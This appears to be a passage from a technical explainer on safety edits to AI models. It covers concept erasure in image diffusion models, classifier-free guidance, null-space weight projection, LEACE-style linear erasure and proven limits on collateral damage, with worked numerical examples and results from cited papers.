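# Can a safety edit change a model's response to some inputs and leave its general prior fixed?

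## Priors, conditions and targeted edits

A safety edit is a change to a trained AI model, made for safety reasons, that alters its responses to a chosen set of inputs. The edit's target is the concept, fact or class of requests behind those inputs. In image models, the usual form is concept erasure, which aims to stop the model from producing one concept, such as nudity, an artist's style or a trademarked character. Retraining a large model for each change would cost far too much, so developers edit the finished model and hope that the rest of it stays the same.

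*SPEED* (2025), a paper on concept erasure, compares methods for stopping Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available text-to-image model, from drawing Snoopy while leaving its other images unchanged. The tests use prompts for Snoopy, for Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu and Hello Kitty, and for everyday scenes from the captioned photo collection MS-COCO. One of the methods, Concept Ablation, fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) to treat the target as some broader concept. It lowered the CLIP score of the Snoopy images, a separate network's rating of how well an image fits its prompt, from 28.51 to 25.44. The score for the Mickey Mouse images went from 26.62 to 26.63.

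By that score, the edit did not affect Mickey, but the FID figures in the same table suggest that it did. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how much two collections of images differ statistically, and identical collections score 0. Comparing the edited model's images with the original's gave 37.08 for Mickey and 21.20 for everyday scenes. FID runs high when the collections are small, so we cannot infer from a score of 37 what share of the images were spoiled. Still, the edited model drew different Mickeys, even though they matched the name as well as the original model's did.

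*SPEED* uses "prior" to mean the model's output on everything except the edit's target (Snoopy, for example), which is what it tries to protect. Other papers use the word for what a model produces with no prompt. An edit can preserve one of these and damage the other, so they need separate names. The unconditional prior is what the model produces, or the distribution it represents, with no prompt or other condition. Retained behaviour is the model's behaviour on all inputs outside the target, and collateral damage is a measured worsening of that behaviour.

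### The empty prompt in an image model

During training, a diffusion model receives images with varying amounts of random noise added and learns to predict that noise. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each of many steps. The prompt is an extra input to the prediction.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to make this prediction both with and without a condition. They replaced the condition by an empty "null" token at random during training. Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Priors Matter!*, put the usual rate of replacement at 5–20%. At each step of drawing, the program then runs the network once with the prompt and once without, and combines the results:

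guided prediction = u + g(c − u)

Classifier-free guidance computes u + g(c − u), where u is the unconditional prediction, c the conditional one and g the guidance factor. (Ho and Salimans write this as (1 + w)c − wu, where g = 1 + w.) At g = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at g = 1 the result is c. Above 1, the result moves past c, away from u, which gives images that fit the prompt more closely and vary less.

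In terms of probability, guidance is also meant to sample an image x for a prompt y from a distribution proportional to p(x) · p(y|x)^g, which is the unconditional prior reweighted by how recognisably each image shows what the prompt describes. The match is only approximate because, as Ho and Salimans point out, the difference c − u comes from an unconstrained network and need not correspond to any real classifier.

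The formula can be rearranged as gc − (g − 1)u. At g = 5, the unconditional prediction u has a coefficient of −4 whatever the prompt is, so damage to u can spoil images unrelated to the target. A developer cannot simply edit c and leave u unchanged, because the same model weights compute both. In *All but One*, Hong, Lee and Woo (2023) centre their argument on how a change to one prediction can affect the other. They therefore require the unconditional prediction to stay fixed while the response to the target changes.

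Keeping the unconditional prior exactly fixed can preserve images that the edit is meant to remove. In a perfectly trained model, this prior is the average of the conditional distributions, each weighted by how often its caption appears in training. If the training data included pictures of Snoopy, the prior includes some too. Other methods use the prior as the target for an erased concept. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) uses the original model's marginal distribution, its output averaged over prompts, on the ground that this is the closest distribution to the original that carries no information about the concept. In the guidance formula, that would make c equal to u for a Snoopy prompt, so the bracket would be zero and the model would generate an unprompted image at any value of g.

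Some newer image models are autoregressive, meaning that they build a picture token by token, as a language model builds a sentence. They also apply guidance to the scores (logits) for each possible next token. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (2026) found that the top-ranked tokens are largely the same with and without a prompt, at least when the model continues from images made with a suitable guidance factor. If that holds widely, the prompt corrects the unconditional output, and most of the picture comes from the general prior, which a targeted edit is meant to leave fixed.

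### What "the prior" means in a language model

Language models are not trained with a null token, but they do have a kind of unconditional distribution. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) sets out the standard definition, in which every string begins with a beginning-of-sequence token and the string's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Sampling from this distribution only requires starting from that first token.

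In *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied the guidance formula to a language model's logits with no extra training. They ran the model with the prompt to get c and without it to get u, but the run for u still began with the prompt's last token, so it was not fully unconditional. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a guidance factor of 1.5 raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 73.6% to 81.3%.

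What counts as no prompt is unclear for a chat model, because its developer trains it on text inside a template, with markers before and after the user's words. *Magpie* (2024) describes "prompting aligned LLMs with nothing", where the input is the template up to where the user's words would start, and the model generates a plausible user request. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, instead removed the template and gave 16 models short neutral openings such as "Actually,". Across 256,000 samples, the topics that came up most differed between model families. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time. With the template restored, the replies were often just questions about what the user wanted.

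The text a model writes unprompted is also a poor guide to its ability. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its samples, yet Kwon and Zou note that its results on law benchmarks are not necessarily worse than those of other models. An edit that wiped out its legal knowledge would hardly show in unprompted text. So when researchers promise to preserve a language model's prior, or its general ability, they nearly always mean its behaviour on ordinary prompts, which is retained behaviour.

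### What the common measures pick up

| Measure | What the tester compares | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional samples | Images from the empty prompt, before and after the edit | Unconditional prior |
| FID on general captions | Statistics of whole collections of images | Retained behaviour, on average |
| CLIP score on other prompts | Fit between each image and its prompt | Retained behaviour, as far as subject matter goes |
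| Scores on neighbouring concepts | Images of things close to the target | Retained behaviour where damage is likeliest |
| MMLU | Answers to multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | Retained behaviour: general knowledge |
| Specificity | Answers about facts that the edit should not touch | Retained behaviour: locality |

Only unconditional samples test the unconditional prior directly. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues used them to show that several models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion could no longer draw realistic images without a condition, although Stable Diffusion could. FID on general captions mixes the two senses of "prior", because the images are normally guided and so depend on both u and c. A bad FID therefore doesn't show which of them went wrong, and a good FID can hide changes that cancel out over thousands of images. *TILDE* (2026) therefore requires erasure to keep outputs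 close prompt by prompt, even when aggregate scores match.

When measuring an edit's side effects, the choice of test prompts can matter more than the choice of score. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed single facts in the language model GPT-2 XL and measured specificity, the usual score for locality (how far an edit leaves other answers unchanged), in two ways. On randomly chosen unrelated facts, a plainly fine-tuned model was right only slightly less often than the unedited one (23.2% against 24.2%). They then ran a harder set of edits and tested subjects close to the edited one, counting how often the model still preferred the true answer to the newly inserted one. Fine-tuning cut that from 78.1% to 40.4%. The edits and scoring differ between the two tests, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Meng and colleagues conclude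 that random facts are an insensitive test because the damage falls mostly on closely related subjects. MMLU has the same weakness, since few of its questions are close to any given target.

### Where an edit can act

Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, where an edit aimed at one input can also change the responses to related inputs. A weight matrix W turns a vector k into a vector v = Wk, which Meng and colleagues treat as looking up the value v by its key k. In their running example, the key encodes "Space Needle" and the value encodes what the model has stored about it, including its location in Seattle. If W is edited so that the same key returns a different value, the model can place the tower in Paris. But W uses the same numbers for every key, unlike a database with a separate row for each, so changing one key's value also shifts the values of all keys that overlap with it.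 Editors therefore often choose a protected set, a sample of inputs whose keys must keep returning the same values, and confine the update to the null space of those keys, the directions in which it leaves those values unchanged.

In many image models, the natural place for such an edit is cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) used to bring text into the image network. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. At each cross-attention layer, the half-finished image supplies queries Q, and two matrices turn the text vectors into attention keys K and attention values V. The layer returns softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Each region of the image therefore receives an average of the V vectors, weighted by how well its query matches each K vector. These attention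 keys and values differ from the keys and values of the lookup. From here on, "key" and "value" have the lookup sense, in which the text vector for "Snoopy" is the key for both matrices and each matrix's output is a value.

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) edits exactly these two matrices. For each it finds the new W that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ over target keys ‖Wk − v′‖² + Σ over protected keys ‖Wk − W₀k‖²

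W₀ is the old matrix, and v′ is the value that the target should now return, such as the value for "dog". The minimum has an exact formula, so the edit needs no training. *Empty SPACE* (2026) still builds on this approach. In Stable Diffusion, the text encoder turns the empty prompt into vectors like any other string, and those vectors go through the same two matrices. Editing the matrices can therefore also shift u, unless the editor protects the empty prompt's vectors.

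A developer can also leave the weights alone and change activations, the numbers that the network computes while it runs. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, describe one such method, SAeUron, an add-on that splits the activations into separate features and suppresses those for the target. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly, but anyone who holds the weights can remove it. For a more permanent edit to newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, Kumar and colleagues replace the narrow layer between the text encoder and the image network with a trained copy that has separable features, and then disable features in the copy. The copy only approximates the old layer, so every prompt passes through a slightly different model even before anyone disables a feature.

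The remaining place to act is the training gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight. Hong and colleagues train on the difference c − u for the target and block the gradient from flowing through u. This alone doesn't keep u fixed, because training c changes weights that also compute u, so they add a penalty for any drift in u from the original model's prediction.

### What full confinement would require

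Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, write the aim as two conditions. For every target prompt, the probability of an unwanted image must be at most a small δ. For every prompt in a set to be preserved, the distance between the new and old distributions of images must be at most a small ε. Full confinement is the extreme case in which ε is zero and the preserved set contains every input outside the target, including the empty prompt. Someone also has to decide which prompts belong to the target. If the target is Snoopy, for example, "Charlie Brown's dog" is a request for him that doesn't use his name, and "a cartoon beagle" might or might not be a request for him.

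No single kind of evidence covers all of this. A mathematical proof can establish that an edited matrix returns the old values for every key in the protected set, but it covers other inputs only under assumptions about how their keys relate to the protected ones. Experiments and benchmarks run the whole model and can find damage, but they can't rule it out for untested prompts. Replications test whether other researchers can reproduce a good result, and long runs of edits test whether it holds as small errors accumulate. Measurements inside a model test whether an edit to a given matrix can be confined to its target at all. If the target's key is a mixture of protected keys, no update to that matrix can change the target's value without changing the value of at least one protected key. The condition on δ needs its own tests, with reworded prompts and further training, because a model that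 no longer draws Snoopy when asked by name may still be able to draw him.

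## What a projection guarantees, and on what assumptions

A few lines of algebra prove that an edited matrix can keep its old outputs for every protected key. Keeping the edit confined in the whole model depends on four further assumptions, and a matrix with four entries is enough to show how they can fail.

### From a penalty to a projector

The derivation comes from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, a method for changing facts in language models. They edit the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and which fact editors treat as a lookup from keys to values. Let the columns of a matrix K₁ be the target keys, and the columns of V₁ the values that those keys should now return. K₀ and V₀ hold the protected keys and their present values, so WK₀ = V₀. Earlier editors look for the update Δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

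‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

Unified Concept Editing minimises nearly the same sum in image models. Because WK₀ = V₀, the second term is just ‖ΔK₀‖², the total change in the protected outputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

where R is the change that the target outputs still need. This is protection by a soft penalty. When the two terms conflict, the solution gives up some of the edit and some of the protection, and a heavier weight on the second term only moves the balance.

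The null-space version replaces Δ by ΔP, where P is a projector chosen so that PK₀ = 0. Then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = V₀

whatever Δ is. The protected outputs can't change, so the protection term drops out of the sum and the editor can concentrate on the target. Fang and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the update to keep the solution stable, and for a single edit they get

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

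For a series of edits they also penalise changes to the keys edited earlier.

To build P, an editor needs the directions in which no protected key has any component. K₀ typically has 100,000 columns, one for each fact picked at random from Wikipedia, so Fang and colleagues instead use K₀K₀ᵀ, a much smaller square matrix with the same null space. For a unit eigenvector u, the eigenvalue is the sum of (u·k)² over all protected keys k, so it is zero only if every protected key is at right angles to u. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero form the columns of a matrix U, and the projector is P = UUᵀ. P depends only on the protected set, so the editor computes it once and can reuse it for any target.

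The result holds for any number of updates of any size, because a sum of updates of the form ΔP has the same form. Any weighted sum of protected keys also keeps its old output, even if that sum is not on the protected list.

### The example

Suppose W is the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The protected key is (1, 0). The target key is (1, 1), and its output must change by (−1, 0).

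Without protection, the smallest update that does this is r kᵀ/‖k‖², where k is the target key and r is the required change. Its top row is (−0.5, −0.5), and the rest is zero. In the projected version, P removes the first coordinate, so Pk = (0, 1), and the update r(Pk)ᵀ/‖Pk‖² has the top row (0, −1). Both versions omit the penalty on size so that they reach the target exactly.

| Key | Change in output, plain update | Change in output, projected update |
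|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the target | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (1, 0), protected | (−0.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1), on neither list | (−0.5, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The projection protects (1, 0) completely, but it doubles the damage to (0, 1).

The soft penalty gives exactly the projected update in this example, because the protected key and the target key point in different directions, so a matrix can make the full change to the target's output and leave the protected output fixed. The methods differ once the protected keys span the space. If (0, 1) joins the protected set, the soft penalty makes two-thirds of the intended change to the target's output and shifts each protected output by a third of the intended change. The projector becomes the zero matrix, so projection allows no edit.

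### What has to hold in a real model

The doubled damage to (0, 1) comes from assuming that the protected set covers everything that matters. A projected update that reaches its target is never smaller than the plain one, because it has to produce the same change using only the part of the target key that lies outside the protected directions. If the unprotected directions carry something that nobody listed, such as a language or a cartoon character that the sample happened to miss, protecting the common inputs makes the damage to the rare one worse. In principle, the editor can easily protect the unconditional prior by adding the empty prompt's few keys to K₀, but there is no such short list for all the behaviour the model should retain.

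The proof also assumes that K₀K₀ᵀ has a nonzero null space. When there are many more protected keys than dimensions, the keys probably point at least slightly in every direction. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) object in *BetaEdit* that K₀K₀ᵀ is therefore typically full rank, meaning that none of its eigenvalues is zero. The null space then contains only the zero vector, and the exact projector allows no edit. Fang and colleagues note in a footnote that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so they treat every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as part of the null space. (Liu and colleagues give 0.02 as an example cut-off.) PK₀ is then no longer zero, and every edit changes the protected outputs a little. Liu and colleagues call this knowledge leakage and measure it as ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖.

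A cut-off still gives a guarantee, but a weaker one. If every direction that P lets through has an eigenvalue of at most τ, the leakage is at most √τ times the size of the update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), or a tenth of that size at τ = 0.01. This bound grows with the update, and a long series of edits can add up to a large update, so small leaks can accumulate, as Liu and colleagues found in their measurements. To limit this, they keep the projector and put the soft penalty ‖ΔK₀‖² back into the sum. They also prove that including the keys of earlier edits makes the accumulated update smaller, which lowers the bound. That theorem assumes that the edits never partly cancel one another (formally, that no two updates have a negative inner product).

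The closer the target key lies to the protected ones, the larger the update must be. Suppose the target key is (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 1). It is almost parallel to the protected key, and P leaves only (0, 0.1) of it. To change the output by (−1, 0), the update then needs the top row (0, −10), whereas the plain update would have a size of about 1. Now suppose the protected key is really (1, 0.01), and the editor mistook its second coordinate for zero. The protected key's output changes by (−0.1, 0), so an error of 1% in the key produces an error of 10% in the output.

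The same thing happens when the protected set contains both (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). These vectors span the plane, so there is no exact null space. But the smaller eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ is about 0.00005, which the cut-off treats as zero. The edit then shifts the two protected outputs by about 0.05 each, in opposite directions.

A penalty on the size of the update prevents this growth but weakens the edit. With the weight of 1 that Fang and colleagues use, the output for the key (1, 0.1) would move only about 1% of the way to the intended output, though the percentage would differ for real keys, which have other lengths. With or without the penalty, the method is weakest for protected inputs that resemble the target. These inputs are often the ones that most need protection, as Meng and colleagues found when fine-tuning did most of its damage to subjects close to the edited one.

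For image models with cross-attention, the guarantee for one matrix can extend exactly to the model's output. The key and value matrices receive the text encoder's vectors directly, and the edit doesn't change the encoder. If every vector of a prompt lies in the span of the protected keys, every edited matrix gives the same outputs as before, so the network makes the same prediction at every denoising step and produces the same image from the same starting noise. If the vectors of the empty prompt are in the span too, both u and c in the guidance formula stay fixed for that prompt. But the encoder's vectors depend on context, so protecting those for "Mickey Mouse" doesn't automatically protect those for "Mickey Mouse on a bicycle".

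In a language model, the keys at one layer depend on all the text so far and on how earlier layers processed it. If the first edited layer returns its old values at every token, the next one receives its old keys, and so on up to the output. But any change in one layer's values changes the keys that reach the next. Liu and colleagues edit five consecutive layers of LLaMA3-8B, so the last of the five may receive keys outside the protected set. The algebra does not bound the effect of such a change once it passes through the later, nonlinear parts of the network.

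### Projecting gradients and activations

A developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests takes thousands of small steps and has no finished update to project. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, project the gradient at each step instead. They choose a few small reference datasets for abilities such as reasoning and coding, and compute the gradient g of the loss L on each one. For a small change δ in the model's parameters θ,

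L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ

so a step at right angles to g leaves that loss unchanged, to first order. The method removes from the safety gradient everything that lies in the span of the reference gradients, and takes the step with what is left.

Keeping an update at right angles to a few loss gradients protects much less than PK₀ = 0 does. It holds only a few average losses fixed, and an average can stay the same while the individual answers behind it change. It also ignores curvature. The loss x + 50y² has the gradient (1, 0) at the origin, so a step of 0.1 in the y direction is at right angles to the gradient but still raises the loss by 0.5. If the model is already near its best on the reference data, the gradient is close to zero and the neglected curvature causes most of the damage. The gradients also change direction during training, so Sun and colleagues recompute them at intervals. They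 describe their result as first-order and say explicitly that it is not a global guarantee. The advantage of their method is that ruling out a handful of directions among billions of parameters leaves ample room for the edit.

Training can also have the exact guarantee if the developer multiplies each gradient of W by the P built from the protected keys. Each plain gradient step then has the form ΔP, and so does the sum of the steps. The guarantee holds only while the protected keys stay fixed, and they change as soon as training changes the layers below.

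Projecting activations removes the part of the activation that carries the target, whereas the projector in a null-space edit removes the part of an update that would affect protected inputs. If the target is represented along a unit vector u, the edit turns each activation x into x − u(u·x). It uses no protected set and changes every activation that has a nonzero component along u. In two dimensions, removing the direction (1, 1) turns the activation (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), even though the edit was not aimed at (1, 0). Some change to other inputs is therefore part of the method, and the theory concerns how small that change can be.

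### Removing a concept at the least cost

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) answered this for linear erasure. The aim is to change a model's vectors x so that no linear classifier can use them to predict a concept z, such as the gender of the person a text describes, better than it could by always giving the same answer. The paper calls this linear guardedness.

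The average vector x is the same for every value of z, or equivalently, x and z have zero covariance, if and only if no linear classifier can predict z from x better than a constant answer under any convex loss. Because the loss is convex, a linear classifier's average loss on the individual vectors is at least as high as it would be if each vector were replaced by the average of its class. If those averages are equal, the classifier would then receive the same input for every class, so it can do no better than a constant answer. Conversely, Belrose and colleagues show that if no linear classifier beats a constant answer under cross-entropy loss, the averages must be equal.

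An edit of the form x → Mx + b, for some matrix M and vector b, achieves guardedness if and only if MΣ = 0, where Σ is the covariance between x and z. This condition has the same form as PK₀ = 0 in the weight edit, but there the null space of P contains what the editor wants to keep, while in concept erasure the null space of M contains what the editor wants to remove.

Many matrices satisfy MΣ = 0. LEACE uses the one that minimizes the average squared distance between the old and new vectors. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions (whitening), removes the concept's direction with an orthogonal projection, and undoes the rescaling. The same matrix is optimal for every distance defined by an inner product.

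Suppose that x has two uncorrelated, zero-mean features, x₁ and x₂, with variances 1 and 9, and that a yes-or-no concept has the same covariance with each. Every eraser of this kind that removes only one direction must subtract the same amount from both features. The orthogonal projection subtracts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ from each, which moves x by an average squared distance of 5. LEACE subtracts 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ from each, which moves x by an average squared distance of 1.8. LEACE estimates the concept mostly from x₁, where the concept explains a larger share of the variance, so it changes less of the variation unrelated to the concept.

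In a test on short biographies, Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from the embeddings of BERT, an older language model. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasure does much more damage when the model relies on the concept. When they used LEACE to remove parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of LLaMA-7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, even though LEACE makes the smallest possible change to the vectors. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. SAL, an earlier eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between features, raised it to 3.24.

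The theorem assumes that the vectors have finite variance and that their true means and covariances are known. In practice, these are estimated from a sample. The theorem also covers only edits of the form Mx + b and only linear classifiers. A neural network is nonlinear, so it may be able to detect a concept that a linear probe can't. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear model without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They point out that, in the worst case, the vectors could contain the concept in encrypted form.

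Later work on nonlinear erasure relies more on experiments than on theorems. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) train a nonlinear probe to find the concept, push each vector in the direction that weakens the probe's signal, and keep only the part of the push that follows the natural variation among the vector's nearest neighbours. They repeat this many times, retraining the probe at intervals. Across 119 settings in text and images, this improved on earlier erasers while doing similar damage to other information. The experiments support the hypothesis that an edit does less harm if it stays where natural activations lie, but they don't establish a bound on that harm.

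### Trade-offs that better methods cannot remove

How much can survive if the erasure has to be perfect, against any reader at all? *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the answer in terms of mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let X be the original representation, A the concept and Z the erased representation, computed from X alone. If Z reveals nothing about A, then

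I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains about X once A is known. X contained H(X) bits, so the loss is at least H(X) − H(X | A), which is the information X carried about the concept. A representation that keeps k bits more than H(X | A) must leak at least k bits about the concept.

The paper's example has four representations, two for each of two equally likely values of the concept. Both pairs have the same two probabilities, so an eraser can map each representation in one pair to the same symbol as its equally likely counterpart in the other. If all four representations are equally likely, the original holds two bits, one of which is the concept. The eraser keeps the other bit and reveals nothing about the concept, so it reaches the bound.

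The theorem assumes that there are finitely many representations, that they outnumber the concept's values, and that no representation occurs under two values. The paper shows that erasure can reach the bound when the groups of representations for each value have the same probabilities, in any order. If one group splits 50–50 and the other 90–10, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information than the concept itself contains.

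This limit is fairly mild, but the theorem doesn't show that a safety edit could get so close to it, because it counts bits without measuring whether the model can still use them. When the representations within each group are equally likely, any one-to-one relabelling reaches the bound, even a random one. A new classifier could learn the relabelled code, but the later layers of a finished model were trained on the old code and wouldn't process the new vectors correctly. The behaviour the edit was meant to retain could therefore collapse even with every permitted bit still present.

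*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) makes the same distinction for linear erasers. Its method, SPLICE, removes a concept as LEACE does and also exactly preserves the covariance between the vectors and a chosen task. This is possible only if, after whitening, the directions that carry the task and those that carry the concept share only the zero vector, because an edit can't both delete a direction and keep it.

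They also prove that the extra care sometimes makes no difference. If two erasers delete the same directions and a developer then retrains a linear classifier on the result, without regularisation and with a loss that has a single best solution, the predictions are identical. LEACE, SPLICE and cruder projections are then equally good. The choice matters when the later layers stay frozen, as they do after most safety edits.

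*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a recent, less encouraging reply to this line of work. It considers a task and an unwanted attribute that tend to occur together. In its main example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the attribute to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A linear score that detects collapsed lungs and reveals nothing about tubes beyond what the diagnosis implies must be higher on average in the tube group, because more of those patients have a collapsed lung. Linear guardedness requires the two groups to have equal average scores, so it rules out such a score.

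After erasure, a linear score can still detect collapsed lungs, but only if it also differs between patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis. The theorem assumes that the task and the attribute are both yes-or-no and that they are associated, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the data. It also applies to SPLICE. A second version covers nonlinear scores when the eraser makes the vectors fully independent of the attribute.

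This fits an odd result in the LEACE experiment. Erasure reduced the gap between how often the profession classifier recognised women and men of the same profession from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier on the erased biographies, its accuracy recovered slightly, to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. The averages for men and women were equal overall, but a new classifier could still use differences within professions.

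He and colleagues propose erasing only the differences within each diagnosis, which leaves the tube predictable from the diagnosis. This removes at most two directions and preserves more of the task, but someone has to decide in advance that the association between tube and diagnosis is acceptable. As with LEACE, the guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the eraser.

For image models, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derive a lower bound on collateral damage itself. They record the cross-attention activations at one layer and one drawing step. The region of a concept, such as "horse", consists of the activations for prompts that produce a picture of one. Let κ be the fraction of the target's region (slightly widened) that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. If the edited model draws the target with probability at most ε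 for any prompt, the average shift γ in the activations for other concepts satisfies

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here L is the maximum rate at which the probability of drawing something can change as the activations move. If a prompt used to produce a horse almost surely and now does so with probability ε, the edit must have moved its activation by at least (1 − ε)/L. Where donkeys share the region, the edit moves their activations too, so any overlap makes it impossible to erase one concept perfectly and preserve the other perfectly.

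The proof depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that L exists, so that small shifts in activation never cause large jumps in what the model draws. The second is that a successful edit moves every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance, whichever prompt produced it. The second comes close to assuming the conclusion, because two prompts can have similar activations at the chosen layer and differ elsewhere in the network, and an edit might use that difference to change one and spare the other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the layer doesn't determine the image by itself. The proof also needs a regularity condition to get from a share of the region's volume to a share of all other prompts, since donkeys, for example, may fill most of the horse region and still be a tiny part of everything people ask for.

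The null-space example is consistent with the bound because its target and protected keys were different vectors, and a matrix can treat different vectors differently. If "horse" and "donkey" gave the same key, no matrix could change the output for one and not the other. Between those extremes, the bound is better evidence about which targets are hard than about how much damage to expect. Wang and colleagues estimated κ at 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs in Stable Diffusion 1.4. STEREO, one of the most aggressive erasers they tested, shifted the activations of neighbouring concepts by an average of 76 units when it erased castles and 257 when it erased dogs. None of the thirteen methods in the study averaged both more than 90% erasure and more than 80% preservation of neighbours. The estimates of κ are less reliable. At an earlier step of image generation, the estimate for castles is 0.77,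 so Wang and colleagues rely only on the ranking of the concepts, which was more stable.

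## Experiments that edit an image model's response to text and hold its unconditional output fixed

Most concept erasure methods train the image model for a few hundred steps instead of using a projection. The loss defines what the model should predict when the prompt names the target concept. The same weights compute the conditional prediction c and the unconditional prediction u, so this training can change both. The methods differ mainly in how they treat u.

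### Training a model to steer away from a prompt

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced one of the earliest methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still uses as a baseline. ESD needs the name of the concept but no images. For a partly denoised image, a frozen copy of the original model supplies two predictions: c₀, with the concept's name as the prompt, and u₀, with an empty prompt. ESD then trains the edited model until its own conditional prediction matches

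u₀ − η(c₀ − u₀)

This is the guidance formula with −η in place of g, so the prompt "Van Gogh" steers the model away from Van Gogh. The more recognisably an image shows the concept, the less likely it becomes. Generating images with ordinary guidance strengthens this effect. If u still equals u₀, the guided prediction for the erased prompt is u₀ − gη(c₀ − u₀). At η = 1, the model moves away from the concept as strongly as it used to move towards it.

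The loss contains u₀ only as part of the target. No term in it penalises a change in u. Gandikota and colleagues instead limited side effects by choosing which weights to train. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the text enters. ESD-u trains all the other layers of the image network. They call these layers "unconditional" because they help to draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". (The name is a little misleading, since both groups of layers take part in computing both c and u.)

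"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" recommends ESD-x for an artist's style, which should disappear only when the prompt names the artist. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-x left other artists' styles almost unchanged, while ESD-u also removed some of his features from those styles. For nudity, the paper recommends ESD-u, because many prompts that lead to nude images never mention nudity. On 4,703 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, ESD-u cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

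This wider reach also affects objects that the edit does not target. Gandikota and colleagues made ten ESD-u models, each with a different kind of object erased, and ran an image classifier on pictures of all ten objects. Average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object and from 78.2% to 63.2% on the other nine. Erasing the French horn lowered accuracy on the other objects the most, from 75.8% to 49.4%.

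The factor η controls the trade-off between removing the target and preserving accuracy on other objects. With nudity as the target, η = 1 removed 83% of it and lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, while η = 10 removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%. The FID on everyday captions did not reflect the 7% loss. It improved at η = 1, from 14.50 to 13.68, perhaps because the captioned photos contain no nudity either.

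The advice about layers may depend on ESD's training target. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) trained only the cross-attention layers but used a different target, and its models produced much less nudity than ESD-x. Its method, SDD, trains the response to the concept's name to match the unconditional prediction, while ESD's target uses negative guidance to go past that prediction. The paper suggests that this negative guidance, and not the choice of layers, may be why ESD-x produced more nudity.

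### Why cross-attention also shapes the unconditional output

ESD-x can affect more than c, because the empty prompt's vectors also go through the cross-attention matrices that it trains. In Stable Diffusion, the text encoder produces 77 vectors for each prompt, and the first, for the start marker, is identical in every prompt because each vector depends only on the tokens up to its own position. If training to erase "nudity" changes the matrices' output for that vector, it changes their output for the empty prompt as well.

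A cross-attention layer also has a query matrix, which processes image features, and an output layer, which processes the attention step's result. Both work the same way whether or not the prompt is empty, so an editor who trains them has no reason to expect the unconditional output u to stay fixed.

Guidance can make a small drift in u expensive. The guided prediction is gc − (g − 1)u. Suppose an edit shifts u by d and leaves c for some unrelated prompt exactly as it was. The guided prediction then becomes

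gc − (g − 1)(u + d) = [gc − (g − 1)u] + (1 − g)d

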